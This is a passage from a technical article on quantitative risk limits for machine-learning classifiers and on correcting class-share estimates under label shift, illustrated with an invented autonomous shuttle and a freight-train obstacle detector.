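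*SHARP* (2026), which measures social harms from language models, computes the average harm in each of four dimensions before applying policy weights. The invented shuttle's engineers can similarly keep the confusion matrix and the harm weights in separate tables. A regulator who thinks mistaking a cyclist for a vehicle should have a weight of 20 instead of 10 can then recalculate the tolerable share in a minute, without another road test.

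### Missed obstacles on freight trains

A railway example shows the calculation with an explicit safety limit. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) analyses a camera system that looks for obstacles on the track ahead of a freight train with no staff on board. *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) extends the work.

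Only a missed obstacle counts as a safety hazard in their analysis. A false alarm stops the train for no reason, which costs time. Taking a car on the track for a cow makes no difference, since the system reports an obstacle either way. In effect the harm weight is 1 for a miss and 0 for everything else, so the whole risk sum shrinks to one product:

hazard rate = obstacle encounters per hour × probability of a miss

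The calculation assumes that the train meets an obstacle, or receives degraded images, twice in 24 hours. Each detection module has two channels, one with a neural network and one with conventional image processing, and reports an obstacle if either channel finds one. Published error rates for such channels were no lower than 0.02, and the worked example uses 0.04. If the channels err independently, the probability that the module misses an obstacle is 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016.

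The tolerable hazard rate is one hazard per ten million hours. Gleirscher and colleagues justify this rate by arguing that a freight train collision endangers fewer people than a passenger train collision.

| Detection system | Calculation | Hazard rate per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One module | 2/24 × 0.0016 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Two modules | 2/24 × 0.0016² | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Three modules | 2/24 × 0.0016³ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
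| Tolerable | | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |

A single module exceeds the limit by a factor of more than a thousand, and two modules together exceed it by a factor of about two. Three together meet it easily, provided that the train brakes whenever they disagree. The first paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵ for a single module, an arithmetic error that the later report corrects.

Neither paper calculates a tolerable encounter rate, but dividing the tolerable hazard rate by the probability that all three modules miss an obstacle gives 24 obstacles an hour, about 290 times the assumed rate. If each module missed 0.5% of obstacles, the top of the range in the analysis, the tolerable rate would be 0.8 an hour, about ten times the assumed rate. The guess of two a day could therefore be much too low without invalidating the safety argument. The invented shuttle has one classifier, and its tolerable cyclist rate is only about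 1.5 times the assumed rate.

The train's large margin depends on its channels missing obstacles independently. Suppose one obstacle in a thousand is so dark or so oddly shaped that every channel misses it. The hazard rate is then at least 8 × 10⁻⁵ an hour, about 800 times the limit, no matter how many modules the train carries. To meet the limit at the assumed encounter rate, shared misses have to stay below about 1.2 in a million obstacles.

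Gleirscher and colleagues address this problem. They expect the sensors to detect fog or snow and stop the train, and they propose a statistical test of whether the two channels of a module rely on the same pixels. That test might expose channels that work alike, but it is hard to see how it could rule out one shared miss in a million. For this train, finding out which obstacles all the channels miss would improve safety more than counting obstacles.

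### When severity levels are only ranks

A severity level is a rank. Level 2 is worse than level 1, but the levels do not measure how much worse, so many engineers object to multiplying them by probabilities.

In Gao and colleagues' results, the choice between two voting methods depends entirely on how many minor errors someone decides a severe error should count as. They combined three classifiers by several voting methods. Weighted voting made 16 severe and 27 minor errors, while simple soft voting, which adds up the classifiers' confidence scores, made 14 severe and 47 minor ones. If a severe error counts as 10 minor ones, both methods total 187. If it counts as 5, weighted voting has the lower and therefore better total, 107 against 117. If it counts as 20, soft voting does, with 327 against 347. (Gao and colleagues report safety scores of 96.96% and 97.12%, although both sets of counts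 give 97.12% by their formula.)

Larger differences can persist when the weights change. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) studies systems that answer questions about medical images and decline to answer when they are too uncertain. It sorts the questions into three tiers by harm and compares equal weights, weights of 1, 2 and 4, and weights of 1, 3 and 9. The ranking of the methods hardly changed. But on one dataset, with an error limit of 20%, the steepest weights roughly halved the share of the workload that any method could handle. On another dataset, that share rose slightly.

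A tolerable rate is an absolute figure, like that share of the workload, so it has the same problem, and ranking the errors by severity isn't enough to support it. Suppose the invented shuttle's engineers raise the weight for mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist from 1 to 3, and the weight for mistaking a cyclist for a pedestrian from 2 to 5. All the errors stay in the same order of severity, but the risk at the assumed shares rises to 0.084, which is above the limit. The tolerable cyclist share falls from 3.1% to 1.7%, which is below the share the shuttle already meets.

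One reply is to give the weights a real unit, such as the one-in-a-million chance of serious injury. A weight of 10 then means that one such error in 100,000 leads to a serious injury, a claim that simulations or incident records can disprove. Such evidence will usually give a range for each weight, and the engineer can calculate the tolerable share using the unfavourable end of each range.

Another reply is to set a separate limit for each severity level and never add errors across levels. The invented shuttle mistakes pedestrians and cyclists for vehicles 0.72 + 0.40 = 1.12 times an hour, and each of these errors has a weight of 10. The operator can limit their rate without deciding how many needless stops equal one such error. This avoids the objection completely, although someone still has to decide which errors belong at each level.

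### Rare catastrophes and hidden trade-offs

Expected harm can be the same for one terrible accident as for many small ones. In the invented unit, a risk of 0.010 per encounter could mean one person seriously injured every 500,000 hours, or one accident every ten million hours that injures twenty. An operator or a regulator may reasonably find the second much harder to accept. Giving mass accidents more weight helps only if people agree on how much worse they are. These accidents are also too rare for field data to correct a bad guess.

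The total risk can also fall while the risk to one group of road users rises. In the mix with 90% vehicles, the disappearance of pedestrians lowers the total slightly, from 0.067 to 0.064, but doesn't benefit cyclists, whom the shuttle mistakes for vehicles twice as often.

Separate limits deal with both problems. ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard for hazards that arise without any malfunction, requires quantitative acceptance criteria for each safety goal, according to *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022). One component may have several goals, and their criteria may conflict. Burton also suggests limits on how failures are spread, such as a maximum number of consecutive errors or equal error rates across classes.

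*No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) applies the same idea to medicine. It scores each answer from an AI system on seven kinds of harm. A score of 0.4 or more on any one of them marks the answer as critical, regardless of the weighted average of all seven.

Suppose the invented operator adds a limit of 0.7 an hour for mistaking a cyclist for a vehicle. With an error probability of 0.10, the shuttle can then meet at most 7 cyclists an hour. When cyclists replace vehicles, the limit on total risk is stricter and allows only about 6.2 cyclists an hour. But in the mix with few pedestrians, the shuttle meets 8 cyclists and makes 0.8 of these errors an hour, so it fails the new limit even though the total risk has fallen. The lowest of the maximum rates set by these limits should trigger a response.

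### The same mistake in different places

Mistaking a cyclist for a vehicle is more dangerous on a narrow street than on a wide one, so a single harm weight for that error is an average over places. Suppose the invented shuttle meets half of its cyclists on narrow streets, where the weight is 16, and half elsewhere, where it is 4. The average is 10, as before. If roadworks then divert bicycles so that 80% of the encounters with cyclists happen on narrow streets, the average weight rises to 13.6. A count of cyclists would show no change, because their share is still 2%, but the risk rises from 0.067 to 0.074 and the tolerable share drops from 3.1% to 2.4%.

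Kaindl and Kramer compare the problem to hardware, which fails with different probabilities at different temperatures. They suggest separate models for different contexts, such as a Californian highway and an old Italian city. In the risk sum, this means treating "cyclist in a narrow street" and "cyclist elsewhere" as two classes, each with its own share, error probabilities and harm weights. The shuttle tracks its position, so it can count the two classes separately with little extra work.

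Engineers can't divide the cases by every condition that affects harm, which include speed, distance, the length of the error and what the driving software does next. Burton notes that a proper requirement would specify how many consecutive misclassifications the system can tolerate before it acts unsafely. Where the engineers can't divide further, they can use the worst weight for all cases. A weight of 16 for every cyclist mistaken for a vehicle gives a tolerable share of 2.1%, barely above the assumed 2%. The operator would then have to improve the classifier or slow the shuttle, and might prefer to pay for the more detailed count.

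### Upper bounds in place of averages

The figure of 3.1% is calculated as if every error probability were exact. In the invented test of 1,000 encounters per class, the classifier labelled 20 pedestrians as vehicles. These 20 errors account for most of the pedestrian class's risk, and another 1,000 pedestrians could easily produce 12 or 28 such errors. When sampling error in all three classes is included, the 95% upper bound on the risk at the assumed shares is about 0.0805. The engineer therefore can't claim with 95% confidence that the shuttle meets its limit of 0.080, even in ordinary traffic.

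Testing 10,000 pedestrians would lower the upper bound to about 0.072. The tolerable cyclist share, which is the highest share at which the upper bound still meets the limit, would then be 2.6%. Testing more cyclists instead would lower the bound less, because the pedestrian share is nine times the cyclist share.

Upper bounds can require a lot of data. For the freight train, Peleska and colleagues want 99.9% confidence that the true probability of a miss is no more than 0.001 above an estimate of 0.04. This takes at least 367,702 test images, and they warn that treating the images as independent is hard to justify.

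Kaindl and Kramer propose bounds from learning theory, which add a margin to the measured error to allow for inputs the classifier has not seen. When they wrote, such bounds for large neural networks were orders of magnitude larger than the measured errors. A bound that loose could help to choose between classifiers, but it would make every tolerable rate zero. A confidence limit from a separate test set is more practical, as long as the test encounters resemble those on the road.

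The same caution applies to the shares. Burton warns that nobody can know the distribution of inputs perfectly for a system as complex as automated driving, so any calculated failure rate is an approximation. For the invented shuttle, the top of the recorded range for cyclists is 2.5% and the cautious tolerable share is 2.6%, which leaves a margin of only 0.1 percentage points. Field counts can reduce the uncertainty in the shares, but not in the error probabilities or the harm weights.

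## Estimating encounter rates from prediction counts

In an ordinary month on its town route, the invented shuttle labels 2.94% of its encounters "cyclist". The safety case assumes 2%, and the highest tolerable share is 3.1%. An engineer who compared these figures directly would report that cyclists had increased by almost half and nearly reached the limit. In fact the number of cyclists has not changed. The classifier recognises 80% of them, but it also labels 1% of vehicles and 3% of pedestrians as cyclists:

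0.80 × 0.01 + 0.18 × 0.03 + 0.02 × 0.80 = 0.0294

This 2.94% is the predicted share, the fraction of encounters that the classifier assigns to a class, rightly or wrongly. The table shows how it changes when cyclists replace vehicles and pedestrians stay at 18%.

| True cyclist share (invented data) | Predicted cyclist share | "Cyclist" labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.36% | None |
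| 2% | 2.94% | 54% |
| 4% | 4.52% | 71% |
| 10% | 9.26% | 86% |

The raw count of "cyclist" labels is too high in town and too low by the river, where missed cyclists outnumber false positives. The count also understates change, rising by only 54% when the true share of cyclists doubles from 2% to 4%.

False positives matter more as a class gets rarer. If cyclists made up 0.1% of the invented shuttle's encounters, about 94% of its "cyclist" labels would be wrong. If cyclist encounters then doubled, the number of those labels would rise by only about 5%, which few people would notice.

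A good classifier can still produce inaccurate class counts. Forman (2008), in *Quantifying counts and costs via classification*, gives the example of tracking influenza cases month by month, where classification errors can substantially bias the estimated prevalence. In an earlier experiment, Forman trained a classifier on 100 positive and 100 negative examples. Its F-measure, which combines precision with the fraction of positives found, was nearly 90%, but its counts were poor when the mix of classes changed.

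### Correcting a two-class count

Suppose for now that the engineers care only about whether an encounter is with a cyclist. The true-positive rate is the fraction of cyclists that the classifier labels "cyclist", and the false-positive rate is the fraction of everything else that it labels "cyclist". If s is the true share of cyclists, then:

predicted share = s × true-positive rate + (1 − s) × false-positive rate

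Solving for s gives the correction:

s = (predicted share − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests, although Gart and Buck had published the idea in 1966. Machine learning researchers call it adjusted classify and count, a name that comes from Forman. The wider task of estimating class shares in unlabelled data is called quantification.

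For the invented shuttle, the true-positive rate is 0.80. Vehicles and pedestrians together produce false cyclists in 0.0134 of all encounters and make up 0.98 of them, so the false-positive rate is 0.0137:

(0.0294 − 0.0137) / (0.80 − 0.0137) = 0.020

When the predicted share is 4.52%, the same formula gives 4.0%.

The two-class formula is weak because its false-positive rate is an average over vehicles and pedestrians. Pedestrians produce three times as many false cyclists as vehicles do, so the average changes with the mix. Suppose the hypothetical town closes the main street to most cars, and the shuttle then meets 20% vehicles, 78% pedestrians and still 2% cyclists. The predicted cyclist share is now 4.14%, from which the formula estimates a true share of 3.5%, above the tolerable share. Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch (2025), in *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy*, warn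 against setting one class against all the others in this way. Grouping the other classes together breaks the label shift assumption when their mix changes, even if each class looks the same as before.

### Correcting all classes at once

The remedy is to write one equation for each label. With v, p and c for the true shares of vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, the invented confusion matrix gives:

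predicted vehicle share = 0.98v + 0.02p + 0.10c

predicted pedestrian share = 0.01v + 0.95p + 0.10c

predicted cyclist share = 0.01v + 0.03p + 0.80c

Three equations with three unknowns have one solution, and for cyclists it is:

c = 1.2565 × predicted cyclist share − 0.0394 × predicted pedestrian share − 0.0124 × predicted vehicle share

The formula gives 2.0% both in ordinary traffic and on the street with few cars, because it subtracts more when the classifier encounters more pedestrians.

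Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, analysed this method for modern classifiers and named it black box shift estimation. Their version solves for the ratio of each class's new share to its share in the labelled data. It treats the classifier as a black box, so the classifier may be biased or inaccurate as long as three conditions hold:

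- Label shift is the only change, so each class still looks the same.
- Every class that occurs in service also occurs in the labelled data.
- The confusion matrix is invertible, which means that no class's pattern of labels is a mixture of the other classes' patterns.

The engineers can check the third condition before the shuttle enters service. The second condition fails for riders of electric scooters. The equations will divide these riders among the counts for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, with no sign that anything is wrong.

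Lipton and colleagues also prove a bound on the error. With n labelled examples, m unlabelled ones and k classes, and with w for the list of share ratios, the squared error of the estimated ratios is very probably at most:

(C / σ²) × (‖w‖² × log n / n + k × log m / m)

C is a fixed constant and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared ratios. The number σ is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix in which each entry is the probability that an example belongs to a particular class and the classifier gives it a particular label. σ falls to zero when the classifier cannot tell some classes apart.

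The bound shows that a shortage of labelled data limits accuracy no matter how many unlabelled encounters the shuttle collects, but it is much too loose to serve as an interval. For a perfect classifier, σ equals the share of the rarest class in the labelled data, which is 0.02 if the data match the invented town route. The bound then applies only with at least about 3 million labelled encounters. If each class has the same number of labelled encounters, the minimum falls to about 6,300. An engineer needs a direct calculation for the specific classifier and route.

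### How uncertain the corrected share is

In five hours, the invented shuttle has about 1,000 encounters and issues about 29 "cyclist" labels. If encounters are independent, the standard error of the predicted share is the square root of 0.0294 × 0.9706 / 1,000, or 0.53 percentage points. The correction divides this by the difference between the true-positive and false-positive rates, 0.786, which raises the standard error to 0.68 points. The 95% interval for the cyclist share is therefore 2.0% plus or minus about 1.3 points. If people labelled the same 1,000 encounters without mistakes, the margin would be 0.9 points.

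The correction divides by the difference between the true-positive and false-positive rates, so weak classifiers give less precise estimates. If a classifier finds 50% of cyclists and has a false-positive rate of 30%, the correction divides by 0.2, which multiplies the standard error by five.

The calculation so far treats the confusion matrix as exact. Suppose the engineers extend the invented test to 2,000 vehicles, and the classifier labels 20 of them as cyclists. The false-cyclist rate is then 1.0%, but a true rate of 0.6% or 1.5% would also fit the result. This uncertainty alone adds about 0.4 percentage points to the interval for the cyclist share, and running the shuttle for longer does not reduce it. If the true rate is 1.4%, the monitor will overstate the cyclist share by 0.4 percentage points every month.

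With 1,000 pedestrians and 1,000 cyclists also in the test, the hypothetical shuttle's 95% margins are as follows. The combined margin is the square root of the sum of their squares.

| Time in service | Encounters | Margin from counting in service | Margin from the test set | Combined margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 1,000 | 1.3 points | 0.5 points | 1.4 points |
| 1 week | 14,000 | 0.4 points | 0.5 points | 0.6 points |
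| 4 weeks | 56,000 | 0.2 points | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |

After five hours, the interval runs from 0.6% to 3.4% and includes the tolerable share, so five hours of data are too few to show whether the true share is tolerable. After four weeks, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the test set. The safety case assumes a share of 2%, give or take half a percentage point. If the estimate has the same margin of error, it would have to fall below about 1% or above 3% before the engineers could say with confidence that the true share was outside the allowed range.

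Testing more cyclists would hardly improve the estimate of the cyclist share, even though the classifier is worst at recognising them. Cyclists make up so few encounters that their row of the confusion matrix contributes less than 0.1 points of error. Vehicles contribute most, because a small error in the rate at which they are misclassified as cyclists applies to 80% of encounters. For this estimate alone, the best division of 100 test encounters would be about 67 vehicles, 26 pedestrians and 7 cyclists. The risk calculation needs many more cyclists than that, and both must draw on the same limited number of test encounters.

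The invented operator already has about 16,000 labelled vehicles in the field recordings that the assumed share is based on. If the engineers run the classifier on these recordings and use the results as the test set, the test set's margin falls from 0.5 to about 0.2 points, and the combined margin after four weeks falls to 0.3. This works only if nobody used the recordings to train the classifier.

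An error in the confusion matrix affects every month's estimate in much the same way, so it matters more for deciding whether the share is tolerable than for comparing months.

### Intervals by resampling

Engineers who don't want to derive a formula can use the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. A computer draws a new test set of the same size from the old one, with repeats allowed, keeping the number in each true class fixed. It draws a new set of service encounters in the same way, recalculates the confusion matrix and the corrected share, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Because some cyclists ride in groups, drawing whole hours or days of service is safer than drawing single encounters.

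Tasche (2019), in *Confidence intervals for class prevalences under prior probability shift*, compared methods by simulation. In each trial, a classifier learned from 100 labelled examples to separate two overlapping bell curves. Each method then used 50 new examples to estimate the share of positives in the population they were drawn from. The true share was 20%, and the intervals were meant to contain it 90% of the time.

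| Classifier in Tasche's simulation | Average interval length, adjusted count | Average interval length, maximum likelihood with bootstrap |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 28 points | 25 points |
| Weak | 67 points | 47 points |

Both methods met the 90% target in these trials. Plain adjusted counts gave the longest intervals because they treat confident and marginal predictions the same. Better classifiers shortened the intervals for every method. Tasche also found that some standard formulas leave out the uncertainty in the training sample, which is the largest source of uncertainty for the invented shuttle after a week.

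A plausible resampling scheme can produce intervals that usually miss the true share of positives. Tasche tested error adjusted bootstrapping, a scheme by Daughton and Paul. Its intervals met their coverage target when the training data had 33% positives and the new data 20%. When the training data had 67% positives, the intervals contained the true share in only 22% of trials, or 14% with a different classification threshold. Anyone who writes a new interval method should test it on simulated data with a large change in class proportions.

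### Negative shares and classes that look alike

The corrected share can be negative. If the invented shuttle issues only 2 "cyclist" labels in an hour of 200 encounters, the predicted share is 1.0%, which is less than the false positives alone should produce, and the two-class formula gives −0.5%. With the assumed mix, the corrected share is negative in about one hour out of fifteen.

A negative share means chance produced fewer false cyclists than usual. The same problem can push another class's share above 100%. Sipka, Sulc and Matas (2021), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation*, give an example with two classes, each classified correctly 80% of the time. If the classifier assigns every item in a sample to the first class, the equations give shares of 4/3 and −1/3, because no real mix would produce only labels for the first class on average.

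Replacing negative values with zero biases the average upward, because it raises results that are too low and leaves those that are too high unchanged. On a hypothetical route with no cyclists, an engineer who corrected each hour separately and replaced the negatives with zero would report an average share of 0.4%. Tasche found a much larger bias with a weak classifier, 50 new examples and a true share of 5%. The average estimates ranged from 8% to 18% across the methods, and Tasche suspects that this replacement was the cause. The monitor should add up the labels over the whole period before correcting them, or keep the negative values until it has averaged them.

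Sipka and colleagues avoid impossible shares by considering only shares that are at least zero and add up to 1, then choosing the ones that make the observed label counts most probable. In their two-class example, this gives 100% and 0%. The method doesn't invert the matrix, so it produces an answer even when the matrix has no inverse. It performed better than existing methods in most of their image experiments.

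The resulting estimate is not always informative. In *Bayesian Quantification with Black-Box Estimators*, Ziegler and Czyż (2023) simulated a classifier that recognises class 1 in 96% of cases but hardly distinguishes classes 2 and 3. It labels class 2 examples correctly 50% of the time and as class 3 48% of the time, and does the reverse for class 3. The matrix is invertible, so black box shift estimation applies in theory, but with 500 labelled and 500 unlabelled examples it returned negative class shares.

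When the true shares of classes 2 and 3 differ by 20 points, their predicted shares differ by only 0.4 points. In a sample of 500, the standard error of the predicted difference is about 2.9 points, and the correction multiplies it by 50, to about 144 points. The sample therefore gives a good estimate of the two classes' combined share but almost no information about how that share divides between them.

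If the invented shuttle's engineers add a class for scooter riders and the classifier often confuses them with cyclists, the monitor should report one combined share for both. To be cautious, the engineers can apply the higher of the two class risks to the whole group. A classifier that separated the two classes better would allow a less cautious risk estimate. Counting for longer with the present classifier would also allow one, but it would take years.

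### Using the classifier's probabilities

Most classifiers produce a probability for each class and report the most probable class as the label. In *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker use these probabilities to estimate each class's share of encounters with expectation-maximisation (EM), a general method for fitting a model when part of the data is hidden. Here, the hidden part is the true class of each encounter.

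1. Start with the class shares in the training data.
2. For each encounter, multiply the classifier's probability for every class by that class's current estimated share divided by its training share. Then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
3. Average the adjusted probabilities over all encounters. The averages are the new estimated shares.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the shares stop changing.

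Suppose the invented classifier learned from data with the assumed mix, and it gives one encounter a probability of 0.60 for vehicle, 0.10 for pedestrian and 0.30 for cyclist. The current estimate of the mix is 78% vehicles, 18% pedestrians and 4% cyclists. Cyclists are now twice as common as in training, so the cyclist probability doubles to 0.60, while the vehicle probability falls slightly to 0.585. After the three probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, the encounter is slightly more likely to be a cyclist (0.47) than a vehicle (0.46), only because the mix has changed.

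The same loop works with labels alone if the engineers use the confusion matrix to calculate the probability of each true class given the label. When the true cyclist share has risen to 4%, the successive estimates are 2.0%, 2.9%, 3.4% and 3.7%, approaching 4.0%. Each round raises the likelihood of the data until it reaches a maximum, which in principle may be only local.

Saerens and colleagues trained a small neural network on an artificial problem with two equally common classes, then tested it on sets of 1,000 cases with different class proportions. They averaged the estimates over ten runs.

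| True share | EM estimate | Confusion-matrix estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.7% | 18.1% |
| 20% | 21.4% | 24.2% |
| 50% | 49.2% | 49.0% |
| 90% | 85.6% | 80.9% |

EM was closer to the true share at every changed mix in the table. But both methods gave estimates too close to the training data's 50%, and estimating 14.7% when the true share is 10% would be a serious error in a safety case. The confusion matrix came from the training set, where a network usually makes fewer mistakes than on new data. This probably made the matrix's correction too weak, which is a good reason to use held-out test data instead.

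EM depends on the probabilities being calibrated. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the encounters to which it gives a 30% chance of being a cyclist are cyclists. Neural networks tend to be overconfident. For a rare class, small errors can add up to a large share of the true count. If the invented classifier gives vehicles a 1.5% chance of being cyclists on average when the right figure is 1%, the 800 vehicles in 1,000 encounters add four extra cyclists to the estimate, compared with 20 real ones. The next round of the loop then starts from an inflated cyclist share.

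Temperature scaling, a common way to make a network less confident, divides all its raw scores by one number. Sipka and colleagues describe work by Alexandari and others showing that this is not enough for EM, perhaps because it still leaves the probabilities of some classes systematically too high. Adding a separate correction for each class worked much better, and EM with this correction outperformed black box shift estimation. The engineers have to fit these corrections on labelled data, so the size of the test set still limits EM.

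Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, try to relax the calibration requirement. Their method, LEIP, first counts the labels of the encounters the classifier is most confident about. It then goes through the rest from most to least confident, adjusts each one's probabilities to the mix counted so far, and adds its most probable class to the count. A final pass adjusts every encounter to the resulting mix and counts again. The method needs only the most probable class to be right after adjustment, not its exact probability.

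LEIP consistently beat EM on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. It is less convincing for a rare class that the classifier recognises poorly. If each of 100 encounters has a 30% chance of involving a cyclist, about 30 will involve one, but a method that counts only the most probable class would count none. Zhang and colleagues state that LEIP assumes an accurate classifier that is confident about most inputs. An engineer should check that this holds for the rarest important class, since overall accuracy could hide poor performance on it.

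### Updating after every encounter

The methods so far process a batch of encounters. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (Hu and Barria, 2025) updates the estimate as each new encounter arrives. Its method starts with a version of EM that adds starting counts to each class, using a Dirichlet distribution like those for uncertain usage profiles. An earlier method, MAPLS, used the same starting count for every class. Hu and Barria let the counts differ and re-estimate them together with the class shares, which suits very uneven mixes.

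The online version replaces the average over the whole batch with a small step towards each new encounter's adjusted probabilities, so the work per update depends on the number of classes, not the number of encounters. On two large image collections, CIFAR100 and ImageNet, the batch version reduced a standard measure of error in the estimated shares by up to 40% compared with the best earlier methods, and the online version reduced it by up to 12%.

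Hu and Barria prove that faster convergence reduces accuracy. A simple running average shows the same trade-off. If each new encounter moves the invented shuttle's estimate a thousandth of the way toward the new observation, the estimate is about as precise as an average over 2,000 encounters. After a sudden change in traffic, the estimate takes about 700 encounters, or three and a half hours, to move halfway to the new share. With a larger step, it would respond sooner but fluctuate more.

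The reduced computation matters for a small device with hundreds of classes. The hypothetical shuttle can store three label counts for each hour and solve three equations whenever someone wants an estimate.

### Bayesian estimates

A Bayesian estimator treats both the class shares and the confusion matrix as unknown. Ziegler and Czyż start with a Dirichlet distribution for the shares and another for each row of the matrix. The labelled test results update the rows, and the counts of predicted labels from service update the shares and the rows together. A sampling program draws thousands of combinations of shares and error rates that are consistent with all the data. The interval for the cyclist share is the range of its values across these draws.

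With this method, no draw contains a negative share, and the intervals automatically include uncertainty from the test set. If the classifier can't separate two classes, the interval for each stays wide, but the interval for their combined share can be narrow.

Ziegler and Czyż compared the most probable values from their model with other estimates in simulations, typically with five classes, 1,000 labelled examples and 500 unlabelled ones. When the class mix changed greatly, the corrected methods performed similarly to one another and raw counts did much worse. In a test on 150 breast tumours, 30% of them malignant, EM estimated 28% and raw counts gave 34%. Ziegler and Czyż argue that a planner should not rely on either figure alone, but should use an interval suited to the risk.

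A safety monitor meant to test an assumption should give that assumption very little weight in its starting distribution. Suppose the invented operator gives full weight to the 20,000 recorded encounters, 400 of them with cyclists, and the cyclist share then doubles from 2% to 4%. Even if people labelled the next 1,000 encounters perfectly and found 40 cyclists, the updated estimate would be 440 out of 21,000, or 2.1%.

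Igiraneza and colleagues use more of the classifier's output in a two-class method called Precise Quantifier. It sorts the predicted probabilities into eight bins, each holding the same number of labelled examples. It learns from the labelled data how positives and negatives spread across the bins, then looks for the mix of the two patterns that explains the bin counts in the new data. Because the patterns are learned, the probabilities don't have to be calibrated. When Igiraneza and colleagues pushed all the probabilities towards the positive class, the results with these bins stayed the same, but with bins of equal width the errors grew and the intervals missed the true share more often.

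Each method's 90% intervals were tested on 1,010 samples per simulated setting, with the true share of positives ranging from 0% to 100%. Precise Quantifier gave the narrowest intervals that still reached the intended coverage when the classifier scored a random positive above a random negative at least 86% of the time. EM with a bootstrap came second. On several real data sets, EM's point estimates were slightly more accurate, but its intervals were usually wider.

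In the simulations, Precise Quantifier was the most precise method when there was more than about one labelled example for every two unlabelled ones, but it lost that advantage when labelled examples were scarcer. After four weeks, the invented shuttle has 4,000 labelled test encounters and 56,000 unlabelled service encounters, a ratio of one to fourteen. The method would suit a count over a shorter period better, but it would still have to treat vehicles and pedestrians as one class.

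Moreo, González and del Coz (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Bayesian Quantification via Compositional Data Analysis*, extend the use of probabilities to many classes. They estimate a smooth density of the classifier's outputs for each true class, then find the mix of densities that best fits the outputs in service. Earlier versions smoothed the outputs as ordinary coordinates, which gave some weight to impossible values such as negative probabilities. The new method rules these values out by using logarithms of ratios between the probabilities. Because logarithms become extreme near zero, it first moves every output slightly towards equal probabilities.

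The tests used 500 samples from each of 42 data sets of tables, texts and images, which had between 2 and 100 classes. The second column below ranks six methods by the accuracy of their single best estimate, where 1 is best. The third shows how far, on average, the coverage of a corresponding 95% interval was from 95% before any further tuning.

| Method in Moreo and colleagues' tests | Average rank for accuracy | Average gap in coverage |
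|---|---|---|
| Raw counts, with bootstrap intervals | 4.6 | 39 points |
| Confusion matrix, with Ziegler and Czyż's intervals | 4.1 | 4 points |
| EM, with Bayesian intervals | 2.5 | 11 points |
| Geometry-aware densities, with Bayesian intervals | 1.9 | 8 points |

Bootstrapping the raw counts gave narrow but misleading intervals, because resampling measures how much a count varies by chance, not whether it is wrong on average. The confusion-matrix method ranked fourth for accuracy among the three corrected methods and their variants, but its intervals were the widest and came closest to their stated coverage. After Moreo and colleagues tuned the interval widths on held-out data, the gap between stated and actual coverage fell to about 3 points for the geometry-aware method and rose to 7 for the confusion-matrix method.

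### Which estimator to use

For a safety monitor, an interval that contains the true share as often as its confidence level implies is more useful than a slightly more accurate single estimate. This favours simple methods whose assumptions an assessor can check.

| Situation | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|
| Only labels are available, with few classes and long counting periods | Matrix correction, with a bootstrap that resamples the test set too |
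| Short counting periods, rare classes or classes that look alike | Ziegler and Czyż's Bayesian version of the matrix correction |
| The engineers can calibrate the probabilities on held-out data | EM with a bootstrap |
| Two classes, a strong classifier and at least half as many labelled as unlabelled examples | Precise Quantifier |
| Many classes and enough labelled data to tune the intervals | Geometry-aware densities |
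| Many classes on a device with little memory | Hu and Barria's online method |

The hypothetical shuttle should use the matrix correction for its routine estimate and the Bayesian version for the interval in the safety case. Both use the same confusion matrix, and a reviewer can check the matrix correction with a calculator. If the shuttle stores its classifier's probabilities, EM is also worth running, because a large disagreement with the other two methods would suggest that the probabilities are badly calibrated or that the appearance of the classes has changed.

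Whichever method the engineers choose, the shuttle should store the raw label counts and the software version. When a later test improves the confusion matrix, the engineers can recalculate every past estimate.

### Objects that nobody counts

All of these estimators start from objects that the classifier labeled. If the detector misses a cyclist, the classifier has nothing to label. The encounter is then left out of both the cyclist count and the total, so the corrected share is a share of detected encounters only.

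Hourly rates, unlike shares, can be corrected for objects that the detector misses. Suppose the detector finds 90% of the cyclists that the shuttle meets, and the matrix correction gives 4 detected cyclists an hour. The true rate is then 4 / 0.90, or about 4.4 an hour. The engineers can build the same correction into the three equations by multiplying each class's probabilities by the fraction of that class that the detector finds. The probabilities for a class then add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the detector misses an object of that class. There are still three label rates and three unknown encounter rates, so the equations have a solution.

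The detection probability can't be estimated from a test set made from detected objects, because such a set contains no missed ones. Published detection figures also need care. Herd and colleagues, for example, report figures for single images, but the shuttle has many images of each cyclist and needs to detect the cyclist in only some of them. The relevant figure is the probability of detecting an encounter in time, under the same merging rule as the counts.

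A second sensor can help estimate the camera's detection probability. Suppose radar on the hypothetical shuttle finds 300 cyclists in a month, and the camera finds 280 of these. The camera's detection probability is then about 93%. If the camera found 360 cyclists in all, the true number would be about 360 / 0.933, or 386. This calculation assumes that the two sensors miss cyclists independently. Both may miss a child on a small bicycle behind a parked van, and the true number is then higher than 386. People who watch the recorded video can find some of the cyclists that both sensors missed, but only those the camera recorded.

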